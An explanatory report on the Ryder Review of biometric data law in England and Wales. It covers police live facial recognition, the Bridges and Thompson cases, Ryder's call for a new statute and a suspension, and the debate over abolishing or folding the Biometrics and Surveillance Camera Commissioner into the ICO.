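# The Ryder Review and the UK Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner

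## The commissioner, the law and why the Review was commissioned

*The Ryder Review* (2022) is an independent legal review of how public bodies and companies in England and Wales collect and use biometric data, which is personal data from someone's body or behaviour that can identify them. Matthew Ryder, a barrister who works on human rights, policing and surveillance, led it. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that the Nuffield Foundation set up in 2018 to study data and AI, commissioned it. Ryder published ten recommendations in June 2022. The main ones were a new statute on biometrics, a halt to live facial recognition in public until that statute and a binding code were in place, and a specialist commissioner with the money and expertise to do the job. England and Wales already had a Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, but the government was proposing to abolish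 the office.

### Biometric data and live facial recognition

Biometric data includes the familiar fingerprints and DNA, as well as faces, irises, voices and habits of movement such as a person's walk or typing rhythm. Under the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR), the country's main data protection law, the data must relate to a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, result from "specific technical processing", and allow or confirm that person's unique identification. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, considers the processing decisive, so whether a photograph counts as biometric data depends mainly on how someone processes it.

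Biometric identification is a matter of probability. Gillian Tully, then the Forensic Science Regulator, told Ryder's team that "there is no such thing as absolute identification from biometrics". The law gives biometric data extra protection only when an organisation uses it to identify individuals. A company that uses faces only to classify people, for instance by sex or mood, may fall outside that protection. Ryder thought this unsatisfactory, since profiling a job applicant can do as much harm as identifying one.

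Live facial recognition identifies people in a moving crowd. The Court of Appeal described how it works in *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020), the leading English case. Officers compile a watchlist, mostly from custody photographs, and software converts each face on it into a set of numbers. A camera films people as they pass. The software picks out each face, converts it in the same way and compares it with the watchlist, giving every comparison a similarity score. A score above a chosen threshold triggers an alert, and an officer compares the two pictures by eye before anyone approaches the person. Lowering the threshold finds more of the people the police are looking for but also flags more of the wrong people.

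South Wales Police, which led the national trials, used such a system about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019. Its watchlists held 400 to 800 people, and the cameras may have scanned around 500,000 faces. The system immediately deleted the biometric data of anyone who did not match, though the force kept the ordinary camera footage for 31 days. Dominic Edgell, an officer in the force, reviewed about a year of deployments and found 290 alerts, 82 correct and 208 wrong. The errors were few compared with the number of faces scanned, but most alerts flagged the wrong person.

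### From DNA retention to the 2012 Act

The commissioner's post goes back to an argument about whether the police could keep people's DNA. Until 2001 the police had to destroy a suspect's fingerprints and DNA sample after an acquittal. Parliament removed that duty in the Criminal Justice and Police Act 2001 and let the police keep the material indefinitely for use in later investigations. Ryder traces the change to one case, in which the police wrongly kept the DNA of a man acquitted of burglary and later used it to convict him of rape. The House of Lords, then the highest court, gave a somewhat different account, in which Parliament had reacted to two cases, a rape and a murder, where prosecutors had compelling DNA evidence but could not use it.

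Two people from Sheffield challenged the new power. Police had arrested S, aged eleven, in January 2001 for attempted robbery, and a court acquitted him that June. They arrested Michael Marper in March 2001 on suspicion of harassing his partner, but the couple reconciled and prosecutors dropped the case. Both asked the police to destroy their samples and fingerprints. The police refused, and three English courts backed the refusal. In the House of Lords in 2004, Lord Steyn doubted that keeping the material interfered with private life. He also cited almost 6,000 DNA profiles that the police had linked to crime scenes and would previously have destroyed. The cases included 53 murders and 94 rapes.

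In *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously that the UK had violated the applicants' right to private life. The court accepted that the bigger database had helped to detect crime, but the figures did not show how many matches had led to convictions or how many had depended on keeping unconvicted people's records indefinitely. It objected most to the "blanket and indiscriminate" reach of the power to keep records, which covered suspects of any age and any recordable offence, however minor, with no time limit and no independent review of whether keeping the material was justified. It added that a state claiming a pioneer role in new technology "bears special responsibility for striking the right balance". Ryder opens his report with this history to warn that the UK could make the same mistake with facial data.

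Parliament responded with the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012. Under the Act, the police may still keep a convicted person's DNA profile and fingerprints indefinitely. If they charged someone with a sufficiently serious offence and the case ended without a conviction, they may keep the material for three years, and a judge may extend that to five. They must normally destroy the physical DNA sample once they have a profile from it. According to the Council of Europe's short account of the case, *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom*, the new approach drew on Scotland's system, which the judges had praised.

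### Two offices, one person

Parliament created two independent posts in the same Act. The Biometrics Commissioner, formally the Commissioner for the Retention and Use of Biometric Material, has a much narrower job than the short title suggests. Paul Wiles, who held the post until 2020, said in a lecture in Leeds that his role was "limited to the police use of DNA and fingerprints".

Within those limits, the commissioner reviews how the police retain and use this material, and reports to the Home Secretary, the minister responsible for policing. He decides applications from the police to keep certain DNA profiles and fingerprints of people without a conviction. He also reviews every "national security determination", a decision by the police under the Act to keep someone's material on national security grounds. The police must send him a copy of each determination, with reasons, within 28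 days. If he concludes that keeping the material is unnecessary, and no other law permits it, he may order its destruction. The Ryder Review's fuller list of his powers describes this role correctly, but another passage states that the commissioner makes the determinations himself. His decisions on particular people's records are his casework functions. The Home Secretary appoints him and provides whatever staff the Home Secretary considers necessary.

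The Surveillance Camera Commissioner has a broader remit but weaker powers. The Home Secretary issues a code of practice on surveillance cameras, and the commissioner encourages compliance with it, reviews how it works and advises on it. He cannot inspect a force or enforce anything. Police forces and local authorities must "have regard" to the code, meaning they must take it into account. Breaching it is not in itself an offence or a ground for a claim, though a court may consider the breach in a case about something else. Private firms can choose whether to follow the code.

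Neither commissioner therefore had enforcement powers over police facial recognition. One could order the police to destroy records, but not facial images, and the other, whose code covered facial recognition cameras, could only advise. The ICO could take enforcement action, but only for breaches of data protection law.

In July 2020 the government announced that one person would hold both posts, and both post-holders criticised the plan. Fraser Sampson, a former police officer turned solicitor, took up the posts on 1 March 2021. In *Appointment of Professor Fraser Sampson*, Sampson (2021) said the posts were joined because regulatory issues overlapped in police facial recognition, "a type of surveillance camera technology with biometrics capabilities". That reason is sensible, but Parliament passed no new law to accompany the change, so Sampson received the existing powers of each post and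 no new power over facial recognition.

### The patchwork of laws, and what *Bridges* decided

No single statute governs biometric data. Ryder describes a "patchwork" of laws, most of which Parliament wrote for more general purposes. The Human Rights Act 1998 requires public authorities, but generally not companies, to respect private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The Data Protection Act 2018 allows the police to process biometric data for identification only with consent or where it is "strictly necessary", and requires them to assess the risks of intrusive processing beforehand. The Equality Act 2010 forbids discrimination, and its public sector equality duty requires authorities to consider how their policies affect groups such as women and ethnic minorities. The Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 and several terrorism statutes regulate the taking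 and keeping of fingerprints, DNA and photographs. Oversight was also patchy. In 2018 the Home Secretary set up a board to coordinate work on police facial recognition. It last met in September 2019, and none of the people Ryder's team spoke to mentioned it.

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, tested this patchwork in court. He had been near South Wales Police's cameras twice, in a shopping street in December 2017 and at a protest outside a defence exhibition in March 2018. He was not on a watchlist. He sought judicial review with support from the campaign group Liberty. He lost in the High Court in September 2019, but won on three of his five grounds in the Court of Appeal in August 2020.

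On appeal, both sides accepted the High Court's finding that the police could use the technology under their common-law (judge-made) power to gather and store information for policing. They disagreed about the rules surrounding that power. Under Article 8, an interference with private life must be "in accordance with the law", so published rules have to limit officers' discretion, and more intrusive measures need more precise rules. The judges placed facial recognition somewhere between the permanent DNA retention in *S and Marper* and ordinary photography, to which the police had compared it. They saw it as a new, automated technique that takes sensitive data from large numbers of people, nearly all of no interest to the police.

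By that standard, the rules did not make clear who could go on a watchlist or where the cameras could go. One police document allowed for "persons where intelligence is required", which, the judges observed, could cover anyone the police were interested in. Another left that category out. On location, the force's lawyer could point only to a description of the kinds of event where officers had already used the system. The rules therefore left "too much discretion" to individual officers, so the force's use of the system was unlawful.

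The force lost on its data protection impact assessment because it had assumed there that its use of the system complied with Article 8, and so had not dealt with the risks that the two gaps created. It also lost on the equality duty because it had never satisfied itself, directly or through an independent check, that the software was free of unacceptable racial or sex bias. The manufacturer would not release details of the faces on which it had trained the software. Edgell had seen no bias in the alerts, but he could not know the sex or ethnicity of the thousands who had passed without triggering one. An officer checked each match, but that was not enough because people misidentify faces too. The Court of Appeal did not find that the software was biased, and noted that there was no clear evidence that it was.

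Bridges lost on proportionality. The judges held that the potential benefits were great and the effect on him minor, and that a negligible effect did not gain weight from the number of other people who had experienced it. They did not need to decide this, because they had already found the use unlawful. The Court of Appeal declared South Wales Police's use unlawful on the two dates "and on an ongoing basis", but it did not ban the technology. The case concerned one force's open use of cameras, and the judges did not consider secret surveillance or a national scheme. They also refused to say whether the missing rules belonged in a national code or in each force's published policies, and they did not call for an Act of Parliament. A force could in principle cure the defects by rewriting its own documents, so Ryder's argument for a statute needed support beyond *Bridges*.

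### How the Review came about

Pressure for a broader inquiry grew before that judgment. The Metropolitan Police had tried live facial recognition at the Notting Hill Carnival in 2017, and critics complained that the Home Office's 2018 biometrics strategy lacked substance and set out no future plans. *The work of the Biometrics Commissioner and the Forensic Science Regulator* (2019), published by the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee on 18 July 2019, called for an independent review of the options for using and keeping biometric data. The government had still not replied by January 2020, when the Ada Lovelace Institute commissioned the review itself. Parliament published the government's response on 19 March 2021 in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Biometrics Commissioner and the Forensic Science Regulator* (2021), after Ryder's team had finished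 its interviews.

The original plan was to hold two public evidence sessions in spring 2020 and publish a final report that October, according to Biometric Update's *Ada Lovelace Institute to review governance of biometric data*. The pandemic disrupted this plan, so the team took evidence remotely between September 2020 and February 2021, and the report came out twenty months late.

Ryder worked with another barrister, a pupil barrister and a consultant on data ethics. None was a computer scientist, so for technical matters they relied on published research and a seven-member advisory board with expertise in genetics, internet law, information systems, criminology and digital policy. They interviewed 24 people by their own count (the annex names 25), for 60 to 90 minutes each. These included two Home Office ministers, both of Sampson's predecessors, staff of the ICO, officers from the Metropolitan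 and West Midlands forces, and campaigners from Liberty and Big Brother Watch. This is a good range for so few people, and it gives some weight to Ryder's report that nearly all of them thought the existing law unfit for purpose. The list does not include South Wales Police, which had more experience of the technology than any other force at the time of *Bridges*, or Sampson, who took office the month after the last interview.

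Ryder writes that the Institute supported the work "without ever seeking to direct it", and that his team based its recommendations on its own analysis. However, the Institute's director, Carly Kind, had already said that reform was "both necessary and urgent" when she announced the Review. Readers can check Ryder's legal analysis against the statutes and judgments he cites, but his account of what the witnesses thought is harder to check because the report gives only short extracts from what they said.

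The Review's evidence is weakest on private companies. Ryder had meant to give them and public bodies equal attention, but companies were less willing to take part, and most of the available research and most of his witnesses' expertise concerned the public sector. The named interviewees include no technology suppliers or retailers. He therefore focused most of the report on public bodies, and his tenth recommendation calls for separate research on private companies.

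## The case for a new law, and for suspending live facial recognition until then

After *Bridges*, a police force could make its use of live facial recognition lawful by writing better rules for itself. Ryder wanted Parliament to set the rules instead, and wanted use of the technology suspended until then.

### What the witnesses thought of the law

Ryder writes in his evidence chapter that none of the people he interviewed thought the legal framework was fit for purpose, though in his summary he writes "nearly all". They disagreed about what should be done. Some expected that changes already on the way would be enough, while Liberty and Big Brother Watch wanted to outlaw live facial recognition. The two ministers, Baroness Williams and Kit Malthouse, wanted a framework that would remove any doubt about the legality of police use, but had no definite plan for getting one. Most interviewees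 favoured a statute, but most had given little thought to what it should contain. Their evidence therefore supports the need for reform more strongly than it supports the particular scheme Ryder proposed.

The police were split on whether a new law was needed. Lindsey Chiswick, then the Metropolitan Police's director of security, thought new guidance would be enough. Chris Todd, a detective chief superintendent in the West Midlands, favoured legislation. He said Parliament had passed the existing laws "before relevant technologies were normalised", which left officers to apply those laws case by case. Tony Porter, Sampson's predecessor as Surveillance Camera Commissioner, was "unimpressed that the police believed all they needed to do was publish guidance".

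Ryder also asked every witness about *Bridges*, and was surprised that some, including ministers, thought the Court of Appeal had found South Wales Police's use lawful. He attributes this to two misunderstandings. Some witnesses assumed the use was lawful because the police had a common-law power to use the technology, but a public body can exercise a power unlawfully, as South Wales Police did. Others reasoned that the force had not "broken" any law, and overlooked what the judges had said about the missing rules and the inadequate impact assessments. Ryder worried that people who misunderstood the problem would be designing the response to it. He does not say how many witnesses were mistaken, and a competent briefing could have corrected them, so the episode is better evidence of confusion in government than of the need for a statute.

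Ryder's stronger argument came from two lawyers at the AI Law Hub, Robin Allen and Dee Masters. They pointed out that people can sue under the Human Rights Act or the Equality Act only after a breach has occurred. Edward Bridges won his case in August 2020, more than two years after the cameras last scanned him. However, data protection law already required the police to assess the risks in advance. South Wales Police's assessment was poor, and nobody outside the force had to approve it before the cameras were turned on.

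### How the new law would work

Recommendation 1 is a "technologically neutral" statute, which would lay down principles and procedures for any biometric technology, including ones that do not exist yet. It would bind companies as well as public bodies. Ryder wanted it to cover four stages in the life of a system: testing, piloting, use and evaluation. Before testing, piloting or using a system on members of the public, an organisation would have to:

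1. carry out and publish an equality impact assessment;
2. carry out and publish a privacy impact assessment that considers groups as well as individuals;
3. assess the accuracy of the particular software it means to use;
4. show that the use is necessary for a legitimate aim and proportionate, and consider whether something less intrusive would do;
5. if it is a public body, refer the plan to an ethics board.

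The reference to groups addresses a complaint Liberty made about *Bridges*. The judges had weighed the cameras' effect on one man, which was slight because the system deleted his data at once. Liberty thought they had missed the effect of scanning a whole crowd.

Ryder also wanted organisations to obtain authorisation from a statutory body, "or at least" consult it, before using a new technology or using an old one in a new way. He did not name the body or choose between authorisation and consultation, which is a large gap because only authorisation would give the body a veto. Most of his interviewees had rejected a system of warrants as cumbersome and opaque.

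Existing duties under human rights, equality and data protection law would continue alongside the new ones (Recommendation 6). The same safeguards would apply to classification as to identification (Recommendation 2). Ryder's examples of classification include iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded border control project that tried to detect lies from travellers' faces, and Origins, software that several UK police forces used to determine whether particular ethnic groups specialised in particular crimes. He compares the weaker protection for classification to lawmakers' earlier mistake of assuming that records of who had contacted whom needed far less protection than the messages themselves. European data protection authorities had called for a ban on sorting people by protected characteristics such as ethnicity, but Ryder did not have enough evidence to join them. Few of his witnesses had considered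 classification, so Recommendation 2 rests mainly on his own reasoning.

A general statute cannot set the maximum size of a watchlist or the accuracy required of a camera. Ryder left such details to codes of practice for particular sectors and technologies (Recommendation 3), beginning with live facial recognition (Recommendation 4). He took the method of enforcement from Scotland, where the police "must comply" with the commissioner's code under the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner Act 2020. Forces in England and Wales need only have regard to the surveillance camera code. If the Scottish code is broken, the commissioner can issue a compliance notice, and ignoring the notice is contempt of court. Breaking the code does not in itself make anyone liable in a civil or criminal court.

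The police already had guidance on live facial recognition, published in March 2022 by the College of Policing, the professional body for the police in England and Wales. It recommended, for example, that an officer of at least superintendent rank who was not running the operation should authorise each deployment in writing. Ryder thought it was probably the most detailed guidance available, but forces were free to depart from it, and it did not cover joint projects with companies. He wanted the binding code to cover those projects and private users such as the Co-op, which had used facial recognition in 18 of its supermarkets.

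Recommendations 7 and 8 would require public bodies to refer their plans to a single national ethics board, whose members could include retired chief constables but nobody with a stake in operational decisions. Chiswick and the College of Policing opposed compulsory referral, arguing that the police would want the advice anyway. Ryder replied that, in that case, compulsion would do them no harm. The board could not forbid a deployment, and Suzanne Shale, who chaired London's policing ethics panel, warned that outside advice can be easy to ignore. Ryder's remedy was to have the board publish its advice and to require any body that went ahead regardless to publish its reasons.

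Ryder states two versions of the deadline for giving those reasons. In the summary, the 14 days run from the decision to go against the advice, but in the chapter heading they run from the advice. Under the heading's version, a force that took a month to decide would already be late. The text under the heading matches the summary, so he probably meant the 14 days to run from the decision.

The board's workload is a harder problem. Ryder wanted it to see "every proposed use" by a public body, apart from rare urgent or sensitive cases. The consultancy Leapwise counted 463 police deployments of live facial recognition between the start of 2024 and late September 2025, or about five a week (Jacques, 2025, *Report calls for national police LFR coordination capability*). One board could hardly give them all serious attention if each deployment is a separate use. If a "use" is a whole programme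 of deployments, the board could cope, but it would not see the individual watchlists and locations that troubled the judges in *Bridges*.

### An invented example

Suppose a police force wants to use live facial recognition in a privately owned shopping centre to find people wanted for robbery. The force and all figures here are invented.

The force begins with the equality assessment, in which it examines whether the software will wrongly flag more women or more Black shoppers, and publishes it. In the privacy assessment, it finds that one camera would scan everyone who visits a sexual health clinic on the ground floor. It then tests the software on volunteers from its own staff and finds one false alert for every 10,000 faces. With 30,000 visitors on a Saturday, officers should expect to stop, or at least look twice at, three innocent people that day. The force has to do this work before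 the system goes live, because the live system deletes the faces it does not match, which removes most of the evidence of bias.

The force must next show that its plan is necessary. Plain-clothes officers with photographs have already failed to find the robbers in the crowd, so the force concludes that a less intrusive method will not work. To keep the plan proportionate, it cuts the watchlist from 2,000 people to the 150 wanted for robbery. It must also show that working with the centre's owner is necessary, and specify what data they will share.

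The ethics board advises against the plan because of the clinic. The force moves that camera, decides to go ahead, and publishes its reasons before switching on any cameras. It consults the statutory body, runs a pilot on four Saturdays, and then starts regular use. If it later adds shoplifters to the watchlist in breach of the code, the regulator can issue a compliance notice, and a chief constable who ignores the notice risks contempt of court. The last stage is evaluation, but the Ryder Review does not explain what this should involve, or whether the force would have to stop if the cameras caught almost nobody.

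### Would guidance have been enough?

Chiswick's position had some merit, since *Bridges* had left the police free to write the missing rules themselves. The police can also revise guidance much faster than Parliament can amend a statute.

The government made the same case at greater length in April 2024. In January, the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee had told the Home Secretary that live facial recognition had no clear legal basis, and had asked for legislation. According to Computer Weekly's *Government dismisses Lords' concerns over facial recognition*, the government said six times in its reply that a "comprehensive legal framework" already existed. It listed the common law, the Police and Criminal Evidence Act, human rights, equality and data protection law, the College of Policing's guidance and the forces' own policies. It considered *Bridges* a test case whose problems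 the police had since solved. The College's guidance now set out who could go on a watchlist and when forces could use the technology, it said, and independent tests of the software satisfied the equality duty.

The Lords also doubted police assurances that the cameras were for serious crime, since watchlists included people wanted for shoplifting and traffic offences. The government answered that a force looking for serious offenders could look for lesser ones at the same time. Karen Yeung, a legal scholar at Birmingham, had told the committee that the police must justify each name on a watchlist. Chiswick had said that officers compiled the lists by type of crime and a superintendent approved them, Computer Weekly reports.

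Two years later the High Court considered part of this dispute. Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, walked past the Metropolitan Police's cameras near London Bridge in February 2024. The system matched him to a picture of his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers questioned him and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, argued that the force's policy left officers too much discretion, as South Wales Police's had. The court dismissed their claim on 21 April 2026 in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police*.

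The September 2024 policy allows live facial recognition only at crime or missing-person hotspots, in protective security operations such as those at major events, and where intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be in a particular place. It sets criteria for watchlists and requires senior authorisation. Before each deployment, officers must assess proportionality, including the risk of deterring lawful protest. The claimants objected that officers could choose hotspots partly by "operational experience", and that these might cover much of London. The judges read the phrase as the force's collective, evidence-based knowledge, to be used with crime data, rather than one officer's hunch. They found that the policy had cured the faults identified in *Bridges*, and rejected the argument that the technology had become materially more intrusive since then.

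Chiswick was right that a force can meet the legal standard in *Bridges* with a written policy and no new statute. The ruling gives less support to the government's broader claim. The High Court examined one force's policy, which that force adopted five months after the government had told the Lords that the problems were solved. It did not examine the policy that applied when officers stopped Thompson. The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or that the force had neglected its equality duty, and Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, observes that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. The decision may not be final, since Starkey (2026), in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition*, reported that an appeal was planned.

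The case for a statute therefore has to rest more on policy than on legal necessity. A statute could give every force the same rules, require outside scrutiny before deployment, and bind private companies, none of which the Metropolitan Police can do by improving its own documents. Although the police had won in court, the government announced in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) that it would legislate.

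### The argument over suspension

Recommendation 5 was the most contentious. Ryder wanted live facial recognition suspended until both the statute and the binding code were in force, but he was inconsistent about the scope of the suspension. His summary applies it to use "in public", while the chapter applies it "in any circumstance" and to private as well as public bodies. Only the second wording would stop a company from scanning faces at the door of a staff-only office.

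Ryder gives two main reasons for a suspension: the number and variety of people calling for a ban, and the defeat of South Wales Police in *Bridges*. He also cites precedents, such as Amazon's one-year pause on police use of its facial recognition software and Microsoft's refusal to sell such software to US police forces until Congress passed a law. These precedents make a pause seem less unusual, but they don't show that England and Wales needed one. He is more persuasive on pilots. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee had been willing to let existing trials continue, but Ryder was not, because the deployments in *Bridges* were themselves pilots and had still violated someone's rights.

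Liberty and Big Brother Watch thought a temporary halt was too weak. They considered the harm to human rights "unmitigable", and Liberty said that fixing the software's errors would only bring "the perfection of surveillance technology". Ryder did not recommend a permanent ban because he could not rule out that the police could use the technology compatibly with people's rights under a proper legal framework. In 2022 he was persuaded that this was not yet possible. The 2026 judgment makes his position harder to maintain in relation to the Metropolitan Police, at least on whether the force's rules are clear enough.

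Porter welcomed most of the Review, including the call for a new legal framework, but opposed the suspension. He told Jacques (2022), in *'Unethical' not to use LFR as a force for good*, that "it is unethical not to use it when it can save lives", and mentioned protecting children from traffickers. He said that legislation could take years, whereas the government could put a strong existing regulator in charge at once. Porter was by then chief privacy officer at Corsight AI, a facial recognition company, so he had a commercial interest in the outcome. He also said that *Bridges* had recognised a framework supporting lawful use, which is close to the misreading that had alarmed Ryder.

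Porter was right about the timetable. In early December 2026, four and a half years after the Ryder Review, the promised law had not been passed, so a suspension would still have been in force. The Review does not estimate how many arrests police would miss during a suspension, so it does not answer Porter's main point. But ministers and police chiefs had little reason to get a law passed quickly, and a suspension would have given them a strong one.

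### Police use since 2022

No national suspension followed, and police use grew quickly. According to Leapwise figures that Jacques reports, ten forces used live facial recognition 613 times between 2015 and late September 2025 and scanned 13.3 million faces. Three-quarters of those deployments were in 2024 and 2025. There is no official national total. A minister said in January 2026 that the Home Office does not hold data on the number of people scanned (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

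The fullest official figures come from London. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests and ten false alerts from more than three million faces scanned between September 2024 and September 2025. Officers spoke to six of the people wrongly flagged, each for under five minutes, and arrested none of them. This is a far better record than South Wales Police had in its early trials, when most alerts were wrong. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged in London were black, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The Metropolitan Police called the imbalance statistically insignificant, and ten cases are too few to establish bias or rule it out.

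The force fixed cameras to street furniture in Croydon, south London, from October 2025 to March 2026. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that more than 470,000 people passed them and officers made 173 arrests. Suspects included people wanted for rape and kidnap. The Home Office says crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the previous year, but comparing it with only one earlier year cannot show how much of the fall was due to the cameras.

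Police in Croydon made about one arrest for every 2,700 people who passed the cameras, but the rate was much lower elsewhere. Essex Police made 117 arrests from 2.2 million scans in 2024 and 2025, or one for every 19,000, according to Guardian figures in Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* (2026). *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that a trial by London's railway police cost £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces, but produced one false match and no arrests directly from facial recognition. The government had told the Lords that such ratios are unfair because they leave out the crimes that the cameras deter. That may be true, but it also makes the benefit hard to measure, and the large differences between forces suggest that the technology's value depends heavily on where and how the police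 use it.

Police use of live facial recognition has continued to expand. The Metropolitan Police first used it at a protest in May 2026, according to Statewatch, and planned permanent cameras on Oxford Street for December, according to Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026). The Home Office has spent £11 million to triple the number of camera vans. Campaigners have asked for something close to Recommendation 5. According to SC Media, Big Brother Watch urged the Met in June 2026 to stop using the technology until Parliament had legislated. Liberty's director told Foot (2026), in *Liberty slams Met on facial recognition*, that the force should pause its use until a legal framework was in place.

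## Who should oversee biometrics: the Review, the commissioner and the plan to abolish his office

A new statute would also need someone to enforce it. In 2022 several bodies shared oversight of biometrics, and the government wanted fewer. Its first idea was to move the commissioner's functions into the ICO. Ryder had doubts about this, and Sampson, who held the office, opposed it outright.

### What Recommendation 9 asks for

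Nearly all of Ryder's witnesses found the existing oversight confusing. Police officers said they did not know where to go for advice. Tully, the former Forensic Science Regulator, pointed to areas that no regulator covered, such as the use of biometrics in the family courts. Even ministers divided the subject, with Williams responsible for biometrics and Malthouse for facial matching. Wiles doubted that the post of Biometrics Commissioner did what Parliament had intended. He said it was "too easy to side-line" because nobody in government or Parliament had to meet the commissioner or act on his recommendations.

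The witnesses disagreed on a remedy. The ICO's staff said the office already had the powers and competence to regulate biometrics. Others replied that almost everything now involves data, so the ICO's remit could become unlimited. Porter thought this might weaken democratic control, and Wiles worried that the ICO's focus on individual privacy would lead it to overlook harm to groups.

Ryder concluded that biometrics needed "a named, prominent Commissioner", but he had no preference between an independent post, perhaps a stronger version of Sampson's office, and one inside the ICO. An independent commissioner would still have to work with the ICO, which is by law the only supervisory authority for data protection, so the two would need a procedure for passing complaints and enforcement requests to each other. A commissioner inside the ICO would avoid that problem, but Ryder thought the public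 might find the commissioner harder to reach and hold to account. He also warned that the ICO could become a "behemoth" with too many subjects to handle any in detail.

Wherever the post was, Ryder wanted the regulator to have:

- enough money, practical support and specialist staff;
- the capacity to monitor biometric systems continuously, because one-off audits soon go out of date;
- the technical skill and legal power to assess systems, including checking their results for bias;
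- expertise in equality law.

Sampson's office fell well short of this list. He could not inspect a camera system or test the software behind it. Recommendation 9 therefore calls for more than keeping the office as it was, although readers could easily mistake it for a defence of Sampson.

In his summary, Ryder would accept a deputy commissioner within the ICO, but in the full chapter he insists on a commissioner. The difference matters because a deputy would answer to the Information Commissioner and could lose arguments over money and priorities without the public hearing of them.

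### The Ada Lovelace Institute's own proposal

On 29 June 2022, the day Ryder's report came out, the Ada Lovelace Institute published its own recommendations in *Countermeasures* (2022), written mainly by Madeleine Chang. The two documents are easy to confuse because *Countermeasures* reprints all ten of Ryder's recommendations in an annex. The Institute itself asked for "a new regulatory function focused on biometric technologies" rather than a commissioner, and wanted this function to be national, independent and properly funded.

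The new function would not necessarily require a new organisation. The Institute suggested that it could have its own statutory basis within the ICO, or at least work closely with the ICO. The Institute was about as flexible as Ryder on where the function should sit, but much more definite about its powers.

Under the Institute's scheme, every biometric technology would have to meet scientific standards of accuracy, reliability and validity. If a use was in the public sector, in a publicly accessible place, or part of a significant decision about someone, the regulator would also decide in advance whether it was proportionate. Without approval, the use would be unlawful. Ryder had left open whether an organisation would need a statutory body's permission or would only have to consult it.

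*Countermeasures* applies the scheme to Southern Co-op, a supermarket chain that used live facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. The supplier would first have to show that its software met the technical standards. The regulator would then consult minority groups and assess the effect on shoppers' rights. The shops could switch on the cameras only if the regulator approved, and it would keep monitoring their use. The regulator would also publish a register of public-sector uses, take complaints through an ombudsperson and report to Parliament every year.

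The Institute based its proposal partly on Ryder's findings and partly on its Citizens' Biometrics Council, a group of 50 adults who studied the evidence and asked for a strong independent body. The group was too small to represent the country, but a bigger problem is that a regulator that had to approve the use of biometrics by schools, shops and police forces would need far more staff than any body then overseeing biometrics.

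### Why the government wanted fewer overseers

The government set out its first plan on 10 September 2021 in *Data: a new direction*, a consultation by the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS). Near the end of the 146-page document, which mostly concerned general data protection, the department proposed that the ICO should absorb the functions of both commissioners, as Sampson's office explained in *DCMS data reform consultation* (2021). The department argued that oversight was "crowded and confusing" and that the police and public would benefit from "a single route for advice, guidance and redress", as quoted in Biometric Update's *UK pitches less oversight for Surveillance, who-knows-what for Biometrics Commissioner role*.

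The ICO and the Surveillance Camera Commissioner had overlapping roles. Both published guidance on cameras, and a police force planning to use live facial recognition had to consider both sets. The confusion that Ryder's police witnesses described also supports the government's diagnosis, though not necessarily its remedy.

In its *Response to DCMS consultation* (2021), the ICO said that the commissioner's work was closely aligned with its own and that it was "open to this expansion", subject to funding and more detail about how a transfer would work. But it warned that the new duties in the consultation as a whole could seriously strain its capacity unless Parliament relieved it of some existing ones. This is decent evidence that the ICO could do the job with more money, but not that biometrics would get much attention there without it.

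### Sampson's case against absorption

Sampson objected first to how the government had handled the plan. In his formal response, *DCMS consultation* (2021), he wrote that officials had explored moving the functions to the ICO in 2020, before his appointment, and that the lack of openness had alarmed both of his predecessors. The 2021 consultation began two days after a consultation on the surveillance camera code closed. Sampson had helped to draft the revised code, but he learned only privately that the government was now consulting on the future of his office. Ministers later gave him a "categorical assurance" that they had not yet decided the policy, according to *Professor Fraser Sampson's response to the DCMS consultation* (2021).

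His most important legal point was that the Biometrics Commissioner is not a regulator. The main casework functions are "quasi-judicial", meaning the commissioner decides individual cases somewhat as a judge would. When the police keep someone's DNA and fingerprints on national security grounds, that person does not know and cannot object, so the commissioner's review is an important protection. In 2018 and 2019 Wiles reviewed more than 800 of these decisions, asking for more information in 10% of cases and ordering the material destroyed in 2%. The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation's *Consultation Response* also describes this function as one of the safeguards for people examined at ports under the Terrorism Act 2000.

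The commissioner's other casework concerns people the police arrested for a serious offence but could not charge. In a 2021 blog post, *What we talk about when we talk about biometrics*, Sampson gave the example of a victim too frightened of reprisals to give evidence. The police would normally have to delete the suspect's records, but they may ask the commissioner to let them keep the records for three years, and the suspect may argue against this. The hardest of Sampson's objections to answer is that the ICO would face an inherent conflict if it took over these decisions, because it might approve the retention of someone's DNA and then receive a data protection complaint from the same person.

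He did not make the same claim about his surveillance camera role, which he wrote had "a regulatory element" because it involved encouraging compliance with a code. He conceded that there was "some logic" in moving parts of that work to the ICO, which could enforce the law and covered the whole UK. But he doubted that the ICO would use its powers, citing research by the surveillance industry publication IPVM that found it had issued no fines over video surveillance in the first three years of the General Data Protection Regulation. In a case that did not concern camera systems, the ICO said in November 2021 that it intended to fine Clearview AI, which had built a facial recognition search engine from online photographs, just over £17 million.

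Sampson argued more broadly that surveillance raises questions that data protection does not cover. A camera at a demonstration may put people off attending, even if it stores no data about them. A public body may buy cameras from a company linked to human rights abuses abroad. The police may also have a duty to consider using facial recognition to protect people from serious crime. This is an argument for using the technology more, and the ICO is not well placed to judge it.

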